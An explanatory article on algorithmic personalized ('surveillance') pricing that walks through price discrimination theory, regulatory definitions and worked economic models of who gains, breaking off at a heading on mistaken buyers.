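# Algorithmic personalized pricing and the exploitation of consumer vulnerability

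## What personalized pricing is and how it is done

Personalized pricing means setting a price or discount for an individual based on data about them. The seller uses details such as the shopper's past purchases, location, or type of phone to estimate the most they would pay, and bases the offer on that estimate. Critics call the practice surveillance pricing.

Sellers charged buyers different prices for the same goods long before the internet. *Issue Spotlight* (2025), by staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency for consumer protection and competition, reports that buyers and sellers often haggled over consumer goods until shops began to attach price tags in the 1870s. After that, most customers of a shop faced the same prices. A website can cheaply offer different prices to different visitors, because each visitor looks at a separate screen and seldom learns what others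 were offered.

Official definitions of personalized pricing differ in breadth. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background note for the OECD, starts from a 2013 definition by the UK's former Office of Fair Trading, which covers prices that vary with what a business thinks people will pay, "whether on an individual or group basis". That includes student discounts, which hardly fit the US Federal Trade Commission's narrower definition. In a policy statement proposed in August 2026, the agency described personalized pricing as the use of personal data to set prices at the amount a company believes an individual consumer will spend, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026).

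### Willingness to pay, surplus and price sensitivity

Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a person would buy a product. It differs from what the person can afford, since someone who badly needs a product may agree to a price that causes them financial hardship.

Suppose a product costs the seller $2 to supply, and four people would pay at most $8, $6, $5 and $4 for it. If the seller must charge everyone the same, the most profitable price is $5. Three people buy at a margin of $3 each, for a total profit of $9. Profit would be $8 at a price of $6, because only two people would buy, and also $8 at a price of $4, because all four would buy but the margin would be only $2.

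Consumer surplus is the value buyers get from their purchases minus the price they pay. At $5, the first buyer gains $3, the second gains $1 and the third gains nothing, for a total of $4. The fourth person doesn't buy, although she would have paid $4 for a product that costs $2 to make. The marketing professor Z. John Zhang used this buyer, with the same valuation, cost and price, in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee to show how a single price for everybody can be wasteful (*Written Testimony of Dr. Z. John Zhang*, 2026).

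Economists measure price sensitivity as elasticity, which is the percentage fall in sales divided by the percentage rise in price that caused it. In the example, going from $5 to $6 is a rise of 20 percent and cuts sales from three to two, a fall of 33 percent, so elasticity is about 1.7. Elasticity can also be calculated for a single shopper by replacing sales with the chance that the shopper buys. A seller would like to charge more to shoppers with low elasticity, whose chance of buying barely falls as the price rises.

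### Three degrees of price discrimination

In economics, price discrimination means charging different buyers different prices for reasons other than cost. The usual classification divides it into three degrees and comes from Arthur Cecil Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920.

Under first-degree price discrimination, each buyer pays the most he or she is willing to pay. The four people above would pay $8, $6, $5 and $4. Profit would rise from $9 to $15, and consumer surplus would fall to zero. The nearest everyday case is a market trader who haggles with every customer, but no trader guesses every customer's limit correctly, and economists treat first-degree discrimination mainly as a benchmark.

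Second-degree price discrimination now usually means a menu of quantities or versions from which buyers choose for themselves. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Personalised Pricing*, give the example of cinema popcorn, which often costs less per gram in the larger box. The cinema needs no information about the customer. (Pigou had something slightly different in mind: a limited ladder of prices, with each unit sold at the highest rung that its buyer would accept.)

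Third-degree price discrimination, or segmentation, means dividing buyers into groups and charging each group its own price. Student and child discounts are familiar examples. Pigou's examples were doctors who charged the poor less than the rich, railways that sold cheap workmen's tickets, and London shopkeepers who set different prices for customers with "good addresses". Setting prices by a visitor's postcode is a modern form of the shopkeepers' practice.

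Pigou held that "in real life the third degree only is found". He argued that bargaining separately with every customer would involve enormous cost and trouble, and would invite mistakes and the bribery of sales agents. Sellers therefore used general rules and published tariffs, and picked groups they could easily recognize. Much of this argument concerned the cost of labour and information, which software has reduced. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the result as a drift from third-degree towards first-degree price discrimination. A student card separates students from everyone else, and an online profile can then separate rich students from poor ones by neighbourhood and device. Each further split brings the price closer to what the individual would pay. Most personalized pricing falls somewhere between the two degrees, so there is no sharp line between pricing for a very small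 segment and pricing for a single person.

Personalized pricing requires three conditions. The seller must be able to tell how much different buyers would pay. It must have enough market power to charge more than cost, or rivals would undercut its high prices. And buyers who get the low price must be unable to resell to those who face the high one, which is why Gonzaga expects the practice more in hotel rooms, flights and digital subscriptions than in durable goods such as computer equipment. Pigou added that buyers must also find it hard to change groups. Rich patients won't become poor to get cheaper medical care, but if a railway charged more to passengers carrying pencils, they would stop carrying them. Online shoppers can similarly try to avoid a higher price by deleting cookies, but only if they know that cookies affect the price.

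### Practices that resemble personalized pricing

Dynamic pricing changes a price for all buyers alike, based on time, stock or total demand. In *Update: dynamic pricing* (2025), the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) defines it somewhat more narrowly, as firms adjusting prices rapidly and frequently as demand changes, and lists air travel, rail, hotels and ride hailing as typical sectors. The CMA therefore excluded Ticketmaster's much-criticized sale of Oasis concert tickets. Ticketmaster had released some standing tickets at one price and, once those sold out, the rest at a much higher price, but it did not adjust prices in response to demand during the sale.

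People often confuse personalized pricing with dynamic pricing, partly because a single shopper often cannot tell them apart. When a traveller returns to an airline's site and finds a higher fare, the cause may be that more seats have sold, or that the airline recorded the earlier visit and concluded that the traveller is serious about buying. Lawmakers also mix up the terms. A 2026 Maryland law against prices based on personal data calls the practice "dynamic pricing". The confusion can also distort the evidence. Zhang uses airline yield management as his main real-world case for personalized pricing, and notes that average US domestic fares have fallen by nearly 40 percent after inflation over three decades. But fares that rise as seats fill and departure nears are mostly dynamic pricing, so the airlines' record is weak evidence about prices based on a passenger's own data.

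In a random price test, a seller shows shoppers different prices at random to learn how demand responds. Two shoppers may then see different prices for reasons unrelated to either of them. In 2000, Amazon customers noticed that DVD prices dropped when they deleted their cookies. Amazon said it had tested prices at random, without using customers' profiles, and refunded those who had paid more. A single pair of unequal prices is consistent with both random testing and personalized pricing, so an outsider has to repeat the comparison and check whether the difference depends on shoppers' data.

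Steering changes which products a person sees first without changing their prices. In 2012, the travel site Orbitz showed pricier hotels to people browsing on Mac computers, because it had found that they were about 40 percent more likely to book four- or five-star hotels. Each room cost the same for everyone. The FTC's 2026 proposal includes a hypothetical example, reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), in which a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and displays its more expensive baby thermometers more prominently. A shopper who buys from the top of the list may well spend more because of a profile, although steering is not personalized pricing in the strict sense.

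### From data to a price

To personalize prices, a seller first has to collect data. Gonzaga distinguishes data that people volunteer, such as a date of birth or delivery address, data that the seller observes, such as past purchases and clicking speed, and data that the seller infers, such as income, health status, loyalty and "behavioural bias". Sellers can also buy profiles from data brokers. In the written testimony *Your Data, Their Profit*, Hedges (2026), a former chief data officer of Visa, explains how sellers use small details of online behaviour to estimate willingness to pay. A visitor who arrives from a coupon site is probably looking for a deal. One who has searched for a specific model may need it urgently, and one who opens many product pages in one session is probably comparing prices.

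Next comes a statistical model. Nobody can observe willingness to pay directly; the seller knows only whether a given visitor bought at the price on the screen. From many such yes-or-no records, analysts fit what statisticians call a discrete-choice model, which estimates the probability of a purchase at each price for a person with given data. Write this probability as q(p | x), where p is the price and x stands for the data. It is the estimated chance that the person's willingness to pay is at least p. A common form is the logit model:

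q(p | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·p)))

Here a is how keen the person is to buy and b is how sensitive they are to price, and the model predicts both from x. To estimate b, the seller needs records of similar people who faced different prices. Random price tests supply these records, which is one reason they so often occur together with personalized pricing.

The seller then picks the price that maximizes expected profit:

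choose p to maximize (p − c) × q(p | x)

where c is the cost of supplying the product. A higher price raises the first factor and lowers the second. Take a product that costs $2, and two visitors, one from a coupon site and one who searched for the exact model. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Price | Coupon visitor: chance of purchase | Expected profit | Direct-search visitor: chance of purchase | Expected profit |
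|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 60% | $1.20 | 90% | $1.80 |
| $5 | 30% | $0.90 | 80% | $2.40 |
| $6 | 10% | $0.40 | 70% | $2.80 |
| $7 | 5% | $0.25 | 50% | $2.50 |

The coupon visitor gets a price of $4 and the direct-search visitor a price of $6. When the price can take any value, setting the derivative of expected profit to zero gives a compact rule:

(p − c) / p = 1 / ε

where ε is the elasticity of the purchase probability at that price. The less sensitive the person, the larger the share of the price that is margin. The data x enter the calculation only through q (unless cost also varies by person), so any trait that keeps a person buying as the price rises will push that person's price up, whatever the reason for it.

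The formula also shows why sellers rarely charge the whole of what someone would pay. Their estimates contain errors, and pricing slightly too high loses the entire sale, while pricing slightly too low loses only a little margin. Competition also restrains them, for which Gonzaga cites an experiment by Vulkan and Shem-Tov (2015). Volunteers acting as sellers competed for fictional consumers, and when they could set personal prices, they charged about 64 percent of each consumer's willingness to pay. This is weak evidence, because the share was the same with two, three or four sellers, and without a single-seller case for comparison, the experiment cannot show how much of the restraint came from competition. Estimation error cannot explain the restraint, because every seller knew what each consumer would pay.

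Finally, the seller presents the price to the shopper. It may appear as an ordinary list price. In 2012, for example, the office-supply chain Staples showed lower prices online to visitors who had a competing shop within about 20 miles. The seller may instead keep the public price the same and email a coupon, or offer a discount only after the shopper leaves without buying the items in their cart. Service and delivery fees can vary by person while the price of the goods does not. The seller can also change the ranking of products to steer shoppers toward particular ones. Some systems then adjust their prices by trial and error as new purchases come in.

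Coupons are an old way to personalize prices, and even a little customer data makes them more profitable. The FTC staff cite a 1996 study by Rossi and colleagues, who found that knowing a single past purchase could raise coupon revenue by 50 percent compared with sending coupons to everyone.

### Discounts and surcharges

Firms tend to describe personalized prices as discounts, but the same prices can be described as surcharges. A seller can post a list price L and grant a personal discount d, or post a lower base price B and add a personal surcharge s. The buyer pays L − d in the first case and B + s in the second, and these are equal when s = L − B − d. In the example above, the seller could list the product at $6 and send the coupon visitor $2 off, or list it at $4 and charge the direct-search visitor $2 extra. Either way, the coupon visitor pays $4 and the direct-search visitor pays $6.

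A discount's real value depends on what the seller would have charged without personalization. If the seller in the table had to set one price for both visitors, it would choose $5, which brings an expected $3.30 from the pair, against $3.00 at $4 and $3.20 at $6. The "$2 off" coupon therefore saves its holder only $1, and the other visitor pays $1 more than under a single price, though the receipt shows no surcharge. If the seller had kept the list price at $5 and sent a $1 coupon, nobody would have paid more. Personal discounts therefore have the same effect as personal surcharges when a seller raises the list price to make room for them. *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026), a glossary by two US advocacy groups, lists this as one form of personalized pricing. A ban on personal surcharges that still allowed personal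 discounts would not prevent it.

Zhang views varying discounts from a stable list price more favorably, as a way for firms to "ease the pain" of higher prices. Describing price differences as discounts seems to reduce buyers' objections only partly. When Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed 1,233 Dutch adults in 2016, more than 80 percent found online price discrimination unacceptable to some degree, and about 65 percent still did when the question described it as a personal discount. The researchers suggest that many people understand that missing a discount resembles paying a premium.

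### Why critics say "surveillance pricing"

The name is part of the dispute. The term "surveillance pricing" emphasizes the tracking of searches, movements and purchases that makes the estimate possible, often without the shopper's knowledge. Zhang calls the label misleading and "unnecessarily prejudicial". The FTC has used both terms. It used "surveillance pricing" under its former chair Lina Khan, when it opened a study of pricing firms in 2024. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that businesses, pricing experts and the current chair, Andrew Ferguson, criticized the phrase. The 2026 proposal uses "personalized pricing" instead.

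Novak (2026), in *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*, treats "surveillance pricing" and "personalized pricing" as synonyms, and for most purposes they are. Some critics define surveillance pricing differently. FTC staff under Khan included the selection of products a person sees as well as the price. Hedges reserves the term for prices based on data that consumers never knowingly agreed to hand over. By his definition, a supermarket that openly uses a loyalty card to tailor discounts is personalizing prices without surveillance, provided its customers understood what they were signing up for.

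## Who gains when a seller can price to each buyer

A monopolist that knows exactly what each buyer would pay can keep all the gains from trade. If it faces an equally well-informed competitor, personalized prices can leave buyers better off than a single posted price would. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how many people a posted price would exclude, who holds the data, and how well buyers can anticipate how sellers will use it.

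The models below measure an outcome by profit, consumer surplus, and their sum, total welfare, which counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. They also assume that willingness to pay equals benefit, so they count a buyer who pays $8 for something she wrongly believes is worth $8 to her as breaking even, however little she benefits from it.

### One seller that knows every buyer's limit

Suppose a seller with no rivals can supply a product at cost c and knows that a buyer values it at v. If v is above c, any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no sale, and the seller does best by charging v. If v is below c, no price suits both, and the product would cost more to make than it is worth to the buyer. The seller therefore makes every sale that creates value and no others. Total welfare is as high as it can be, and the seller gets all of it. Rhodes and Zhou trace this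 benchmark to Pigou in *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (2024).

In the earlier example of four people, perfect discrimination raises profit by $6. Only $2 of that is new value, from the sale to the person who would not buy at the single price. The other $4 comes from people who were already buying.

The result requires a seller that knows exactly how much each buyer is willing to pay and is allowed to use everything it knows. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (Strack and Yang, 2025) shows that if the law makes the seller offer two protected groups the same distribution of prices, some buyers can keep a surplus while others drop out of the market.

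### Segmentation and total output

Most sellers can only sort buyers into groups. Richard Schmalensee (1981) and Hal Varian (1985) showed that charging each group a different price can raise total welfare only if it raises the total quantity sold.

When everyone faces the same price, the units go to the people who value them most. If the seller charges groups different prices but sells the same number of units, some units must go to people who value them less than others who now go without. Selling fewer units is worse, since each lost sale was worth more to the buyer than it cost the seller. Only extra sales can make up for the misallocation, and they may not be enough.

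Suppose a museum has 10,000 adults and 6,000 students as potential visitors, and admitting each one costs it nothing. The most that adults would pay for a ticket is spread evenly from $0 to $10, and the most that students would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $6. The museum's most profitable single price is $4. If it can recognize students, it charges adults $5 and students $3.

| | Single price | Student discount |
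|---|---|---|
| Adult price | $4 | $5 |
| Student price | $4 | $3 |
| Tickets sold | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Profit | $32,000 | $34,000 |
| Consumer surplus | $20,000 | $17,000 |
| Total welfare | $52,000 | $51,000 |

The discount replaces 1,000 adults who value a visit at $4 to $5 with 1,000 students who value it at $3 to $4. In total, the students gain $2,500 and the adults lose $5,500.

The result changes if there are only 2,000 students, with values from $0 to $2. The best single price is then $5, and no student comes. If students are charged $1 instead, half of them come, while adults still pay $5. Sales rise from 5,000 to 6,000, and nobody is worse off. Defenders of price discrimination usually have cases like this in mind, where a discount brings in a group that the single price shut out.

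Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that defence, but add that buyers who are less sensitive to price often end up worse off even when output rises. They also argue that the more finely a seller divides the market, the more surplus generally moves from buyers to sellers.

### What segmentation could do for buyers

Separating adults from students is only one way to divide a market. Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris (2015) studied the possible outcomes across all divisions when a single seller sets the most profitable price for each segment. In their main example, equal numbers of buyers value the product at $1, $2 and $3, and production costs nothing. *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown* (Tekdir, 2026) restates this example.

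Suppose six buyers value a product at $1, six at $2 and six at $3. A seller with no costs who must set a single price would earn $18 at $1, $24 at $2 and $18 at $3, and so charges $2. Profit is then 4/3 of a dollar per person and consumer surplus is 1/3, all of it going to the $3 buyers. The six $1 buyers go without. Under perfect price discrimination, profit would be $2 per person and consumer surplus would be zero.

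A platform that knows every buyer's value can sort buyers into segments and tell the seller only which segment a buyer belongs to. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a simple procedure for this in *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination*. The platform puts as many buyers as it can into a segment where the seller would earn the same by setting its price equal to any buyer value in that segment, then repeats the step with the remaining buyers.

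| Segment | $1 buyers | $2 buyers | $3 buyers | Revenue at a price of $1, $2, $3 | Price charged | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | $12, $12, $12 | $1 | $10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | $3, $6, $6 | $2 | $2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | $3, $6, $0 | $2 | $0 |

Profit is still $24, or 4/3 per person, but everyone now buys, and consumer surplus doubles from $6 to $12, or 2/3 per person. The $1 buyers get the product but no surplus, since they pay exactly what it is worth to them. Their presence in segment A makes a low price worthwhile for the seller, and the entire $6 gain in consumer surplus goes to the two $2 buyers and four $3 buyers who share the segment with them.

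Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved that in any such market, segmentation can produce every combination of profit and consumer surplus within three limits. Consumer surplus cannot be negative, because nobody has to buy. Profit cannot fall below what the best single price earns, because the seller could charge that price in every segment. Their sum cannot exceed the total value of serving everyone worth serving. On a graph, these limits enclose a triangle. In the example, its corners (per person) are a consumer surplus of 2/3 with a profit of 4/3, a consumer surplus of zero with a profit of 2, and a consumer surplus of zero with a profit of 4/3.

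The same three segments can also produce the worst corner, where buyers get nothing and the seller gains nothing. In segments A and B, the seller earns as much from a price of $3 as from the lower price in the table. If it charges $3 in both, profit stays at $24, nine of the 18 people go without, and consumer surplus is zero. The platform can prevent this by merging B and C and moving one $3 buyer from A into the merged segment. The best price is then strictly $1 in A and strictly $2 in the merged segment, and consumer surplus is $11 instead of $12.

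The theorem describes what is possible, but a seller that held the data itself would separate the buyers completely and earn $36. The best outcome for buyers requires someone else to know how much each buyer values the product, to want buyers to gain, and to keep the seller from learning more than each buyer's segment. Tekdir notes that platforms, data brokers and privacy regulators all influence how finely sellers can divide a market. Platforms and brokers often earn their money from sellers, so they have little reason to choose the segments that help buyers most.

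They also rarely know the demand curve. Tekdir therefore assumes that only the range of possible values is known, and asks how well buyers could do in any market within that range. With values of $1, $2 and $3 and a profit of 4/3 per person, buyers could get at most 7/9, compared with 2/3 in the market where the values are equally common. When values can lie anywhere up to a maximum v̄, consumer surplus is at most π ln(v̄/π) at a profit of π, and never more than v̄/e, about 37 percent of the maximum value. A market can reach these limits with one posted price for all buyers if demand gives the seller no reason to prefer a high price to a low one, so the distribution of values can matter as much to buyers as how their data is sorted.

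Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in a secondary claim of the 2015 paper, about whether one fixed price per segment can always reproduce the result of random pricing. The error does not affect the triangle.

### Two sellers who both know the buyer

Competition can reverse the result that holds for a single seller. Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed this in 1988 with a model of two sellers at opposite ends of a street of length 1. Buyers are spread evenly along the street, each wants one unit, and travel costs t per unit of distance. Distance can also represent taste, so a buyer near the left end prefers the left seller's brand. Production costs nothing, and every buyer values the product enough to buy it from one of the sellers.

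Start with posted prices, p₁ on the left and p₂ on the right. A buyer at point x pays p₁ + tx in total if she goes left and p₂ + t(1 − x) if she goes right. The two are equal at

x̂ = 1/2 + (p₂ − p₁) / 2t

The left seller serves everyone up to x̂ and earns p₁x̂. Setting the derivative with respect to p₁ to zero gives p₁ = (t + p₂)/2. The right seller's problem is symmetric, so both charge t and each earns t/2 from its half of the street.

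Now suppose both sellers know where each buyer lives and can quote her a personal price. For a buyer in the left half, the right seller will cut its price all the way to zero before giving up the sale. Buying from the right would then cost her only the travel, t(1 − x). The left seller keeps her as long as its price plus tx is no higher than that, so it charges

p(x) = t(1 − 2x)

Adding up these prices from x = 0 to x = 1/2 gives a profit of t/4, half of what the seller earned before. If t is $4, the posted price is $4. With personal prices, a buyer a tenth of the way along the street pays $3.20, one a quarter of the way along pays $2, and one near the middle pays almost nothing. Only a buyer right next to a seller still pays $4. Everyone shops at the nearer seller in both cases, so total welfare is unchanged, and buyers gain what the sellers lose.

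The sellers would be better off if neither used the data, but each has a reason to use it. Suppose only the left seller personalizes, and it responds to each buyer after the right seller has posted its price. The right seller's best posted price is then t/2, which earns it t/8, while the left seller sells to three quarters of the street and earns 9t/16. The table gives the left seller's profit first.

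| | Right seller posts one price | Right seller personalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Left seller posts one price | t/2, t/2 | t/8, 9t/16 |
| Left seller personalizes | 9t/16, t/8 | t/4, t/4 |

Whatever the other does, a seller earns more by personalizing, so both do it and both end up with t/4.

Some buyers do worse when only one seller has data than when both or neither do. If only the left seller has data, it charges the buyer next door 1.5t, and the quarter of buyers closest to it all pay more than they would if both sellers posted prices. Buyers as a whole still do better on this street than under two posted prices, but that does not hold in general. Rhodes and Zhou find that buyers can be worse off when only some sellers can personalize than when all or none can. In such a market, it could help buyers to make the seller with better data share it with rivals, or to stop that seller from personalizing.

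### When personal prices raise profits despite competition

Thisse and Vives's conclusion that every buyer gains, or at least doesn't lose, depends on buyers being spread evenly along the street. If buyers instead cluster in the middle, with density rising steadily from zero at each end to 2 at the midpoint, many are nearly indifferent between the sellers. Competition for them pushes the posted price down to t/2, while the personal prices stay at t(1 − 2x). Buyers within a quarter of the street from either end, who make up a quarter of all buyers, now pay more under personal prices. Buyers as a group still gain, since the sellers' combined profit falls from t/2 to t/3.

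Rhodes and Zhou show how far this extends, using a model that allows any number of sellers and lets people buy nothing. With personal prices, each buyer pays the seller's cost plus the extra value she places on her favourite product over the next best one. Buyers with a strong preference for one product therefore pay more. They need not be the richest, because a wealthy buyer who would pay a great deal for either of two similar products gets a low price. If everybody would buy under posted prices and strong preferences are not too common, personal prices lower profits and benefit buyers as a group.

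This can reverse when posted prices keep enough people from buying. Rhodes and Zhou change the production cost to vary how many people don't buy, and calculate the effects for two sellers and several common distributions of buyers' values.

| Distribution of values | Sellers gain if posted prices exclude more than about | Buyers lose in total if posted prices exclude more than about |
|---|---|---|
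| Extreme value (the one behind the logit model) | 11% | 18% |
| Normal | 15% | 24% |
| Uniform | 18% | 29% |

Between the two thresholds, both sides gain, because personal prices bring in people who would not buy at posted prices. If buyers' values are exponentially distributed, buyers lose from personal pricing as soon as posted prices exclude anyone. As cost approaches the highest value any buyer holds, personal pricing multiplies profit by a factor between 2 and about 2.7, while consumer surplus falls toward zero as a share of what it would be under posted prices.

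Two mechanisms explain the reversal. First, when cost rises by a dollar, sellers with posted prices absorb part of it because passing it all on would drive too many buyers away, while sellers competing with personal prices pass the full dollar on to anyone who values at least two of the products above cost. Second, as costs rise, more people value only one product above cost. No rival offer is worth taking for these buyers, so the seller of that product can charge them the most they would pay, as a monopolist would.

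An exclusion rate of 18 or 24 percent isn't extreme, so Thisse and Vives's result is a poor default for markets where many people can't or won't pay the going price. Later research on data brokers and privacy nevertheless builds on it, as Rhodes and Zhou point out, and researchers who use the model also assume that everybody buys. That assumption is hard to test in a real market because people who were priced out don't appear in sales records.

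Whether buyers gain also depends on the number of sellers. In Rhodes and Zhou's simulations, personalized pricing helps buyers when there are many sellers, but can hurt them even when the number is moderately high. If new sellers can enter freely, personalized pricing leads to the number of sellers that is best for society, and buyers must gain compared with posted prices (ignoring the requirement that the number of firms be whole). This result is of little help to buyers where entry is slow or costly.

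### Buyers who wait or buy less

So far, buyers have only accepted or refused the price offered. Buyers who know that sellers are watching may change what they do.

Suppose a seller with no production cost meets the same buyers twice. Half of them value the product at $10 each time and half at $4. If the seller keeps no records, it charges $10 both times and earns an average of $10 per person. If it keeps records and buyers don't look ahead, it charges everyone $10 in the first round, then charges $10 to those who bought and $4 to those who didn't, and earns an average of $12 per person.

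A $10 buyer who looks ahead sees that refusing today will get her a price of $4 tomorrow, a gain of $6. She will buy today, and reveal herself, only if today's price is $4 or less. The seller then takes at most $14 from her over the two rounds and $4 from a low-value buyer, an average of $9. It would earn more by promising to ignore its records. Alessandro Acquisti and Hal Varian reached the same conclusion in a more general model in 2005. They found that a single seller that can commit to its pricing policy gains nothing by basing prices on past purchases if buyers are rational and their values don't change. The result also requires buyers to understand the scheme and be patient enough to wait. Tracking becomes more profitable as the share of short-sighted buyers grows.

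*Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2019) studies a buyer who deals with one firm after another. Each firm sees a score based on her earlier purchases and sets its price accordingly. A naive buyer, who doesn't realize that a large purchase raises the prices she faces later, always loses from this, and loses more as the firms' data improve. Reducing her history to a single score doesn't protect her, because the score can predict her willingness to pay as well as the full record.

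A strategic buyer purchases less to keep her score down. She loses the benefit of the units she doesn't buy, but buying less also forces today's seller to lower its price. If her demand is high, the discount applies to many units and can outweigh the harm from later price discrimination, in which case she would rather have firms track her. The gain depends on her being able to vary how much she buys, so it would not carry over directly to someone who needs a single plane ticket.

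It also depends on her seeing the score. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, explains why. A buyer who can see her score recognizes an unusually high price and can turn it down. If the score is hidden, a high price suggests to her that firms rate her highly and will keep charging her a lot. She then expects to buy little in future, so she has less reason to protect her score by cutting back today and becomes less sensitive to price. Firms respond with higher prices. She can end up worse off than a naive buyer, so telling people that scoring exists without showing them their scores may backfire. Such scores are typically hidden from consumers.

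### Buyers who choose what to reveal

Privacy rules often let people choose whether to be tracked. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019) show in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* that when there is only one seller, this choice cannot make any buyer better off than she would be without personalized pricing.

Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and production costs nothing, so the best single price is 1/2. A buyer can prove her exact value or stay silent. If she proves it, the seller charges her that amount, so anyone who values the product above the price for silent buyers stays silent. The silent group therefore includes all the highest-value buyers, and the seller's best price for it is never below 1/2 and can be much higher. In one possible equilibrium, the seller takes silence as a sign of the highest value and charges silent buyers 1, everyone reveals her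 value, and the seller takes the whole surplus.

Partial disclosure can help buyers. Suppose a buyer can prove that her value lies within a range without revealing where. Buyers with values above 1/2 prove only that they are between 1/2 and 1, those between 1/4 and 1/2 prove that they are in that range, and so on. The seller does best to charge each group the lowest value in its range, since a higher price would lose more in sales than it gained in margin. Buyers in the top group pay 1/2, as they would without disclosure. Nearly all the others, who would not have bought without disclosure, now buy at a price below their value. Consumer surplus rises from 1/8 to 1/6 and profit from 1/4 to 1/3.

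This requires proof that nobody can fake, or a buyer who values the product at 0.9 would claim to be in the lowest group. Buyers also have to coordinate on the right ranges, because the bad equilibria remain possible. Ali and colleagues suggest that an intermediary might verify that a buyer's age or income, for example, falls within a range and tell the seller only that range.

With two competing sellers, a simple choice between revealing everything and revealing nothing is enough for buyers to gain, provided they can choose separately for each seller. On Thisse and Vives's street, buyers in the middle half reveal their location to both sellers. Those nearer the ends reveal it only to the distant seller, which cuts its price to zero to try to win them. The nearby seller knows about that offer but can't tell how strongly each of these buyers prefers to buy nearby, so its best price for all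 of them is t/2. No buyer pays more than this, which is half the posted price of t. Ali and colleagues show that all buyers can gain in this way even when they cluster in the middle of the street, a case in which personal prices based on full information would make those near the ends pay more. Their competitive model still assumes that everybody buys, so it doesn't show what would happen in the markets where Rhodes and Zhou find that buyers lose.

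Kuang and colleagues, in a 2026 version of their paper, study what happens if buyers can move freely between segments before a single seller sets its prices. Buyers might delete an account, or use software that makes them appear to be in a country with lower prices. The seller then cannot sustain perfect price discrimination. If the 18 buyers from the earlier example were fully separated, a $3 buyer could move to the $1 segment. The seller would still charge $1 there, because seven sales at $1 earn more than one at $3. She would save $2, and other buyers would do the same.

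The segments that were best for buyers survive when buyers can move freely. In segment A, the seller earns the same at all three prices. If one more $3 buyer joined, it would earn $13 at a price of $1 but $15 at a price of $3, so it would charge $3 and the newcomer would gain nothing by moving. Kuang and colleagues prove that, in general, free movement leaves the seller with exactly the profit it would earn from a single price. Consumer surplus can lie anywhere between its single-price level and the most that any segmentation allows, and no buyer pays more than the single price. They compare the segment that pays this highest price to people who have deleted their accounts and remain anonymous, while everyone else gives up some information for a discount.

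The protection comes from the threat of switching, so it weakens as switching becomes harder. In the three-value example, a cost of less than $1 per switch changes nothing. Between $1 and $2, profit can reach 5/3 per person. At $2 or more, no buyer would find switching worthwhile, so every outcome in the triangle becomes possible again, including perfect discrimination. Kuang and colleagues add that the cost can also represent limited attention, where buyers notice a better deal only if it saves them at least that much.

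## When willingness to pay reflects need or error

In the models so far, a buyer who pays her limit breaks even. But people accept high prices for different reasons, and a buyer who has misjudged the product can end up worse off than if she had not bought it.

### Five reasons to accept a high price

Suppose a shop sells a portable heater, and five customers would each pay up to $90 for it.

| Reason | The customer's situation | What would lower her limit |
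|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | She hates being cold and will use the heater every evening | A change of taste |
| Wealth | She wants it no more than her neighbours do, but $90 means little to her | A fall in income |
| Urgent need | Her boiler failed tonight and she has a newborn | A working boiler |
| No alternatives, or no time to search | No other shop can deliver today | A second shop |
| Misperception | She believes it will halve her heating bill, and it won't | Correct information |

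Having an alternative lowers a buyer's limit without changing the benefit she gets. If the heater is worth $90 to her and a rival shop sells it for $50, but getting there is $10 worth of extra trouble, she will pay the first shop at most $60. If the rival closes, or she doesn't have time to find it, her limit goes back up to $90.

A small budget also lowers the limit. A poor customer might benefit as much as anyone from the heater and still be unable to pay more than $35. Bar-Gill (2019) notes in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* that even perfect price discrimination would leave such a buyer with some benefit she hasn't paid for.

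Informed value is the most a person would pay with correct beliefs about the product and its costs. Willingness to pay differs from informed value only when the person misperceives one of these. The other four customers would still pay $90 if they knew everything about the heater. Charging the family with the broken boiler $90 may be unfair, but they are not mistaken about what they are buying. The reasons can also combine. For example, someone in a hurry has less time to search and is more likely to misjudge.

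Consumers can misperceive a product's benefit or its cost. Bar-Gill describes two people who would get the same benefit from each gym visit and who will both go at most once a month. One of them expects to go every week, and so will pay more for membership than the other, who knows how rarely they will go. In another example, a credit card is worth $60 to a customer and has an annual fee of $50 and a late fee of $25. She will pay late twice, so the card will cost her $100. If she expects never to pay late, she expects it to cost $50, takes the card and loses $40. Underestimating the fees by $50 has the same effect on her decision as overestimating the benefit by $50.

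### What purchase records leave out

Write a buyer's willingness to pay as v + m, where v is informed value and m is the error. She buys if

v + m ≥ p

where p is the price. A person with v = 90 and m = 0 makes exactly the same choices as one with v = 50 and m = 40. Both buy at $85 and refuse at $95. However many prices a seller tests, purchase records reveal only the sum. Personal data do not solve the problem by themselves, because a trait that predicts a high limit, such as shopping late at night, might indicate urgency, wealth or poor judgement.

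Discrimination researchers face a similar problem. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* shows that different combinations of preferences and beliefs can produce the same unequal treatment, so a researcher who overlooks mistaken beliefs may wrongly blame prejudice.

Telling the sources of willingness to pay apart takes other evidence, such as how often the gym member goes or whether the most a customer will pay falls when she learns the facts. But a seller that charges a single upfront price doesn't need to know the source. As Bar-Gill points out, it can price discriminate using total willingness to pay alone, so it can profit from errors without looking for them.

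### Four buyers, one of them mistaken

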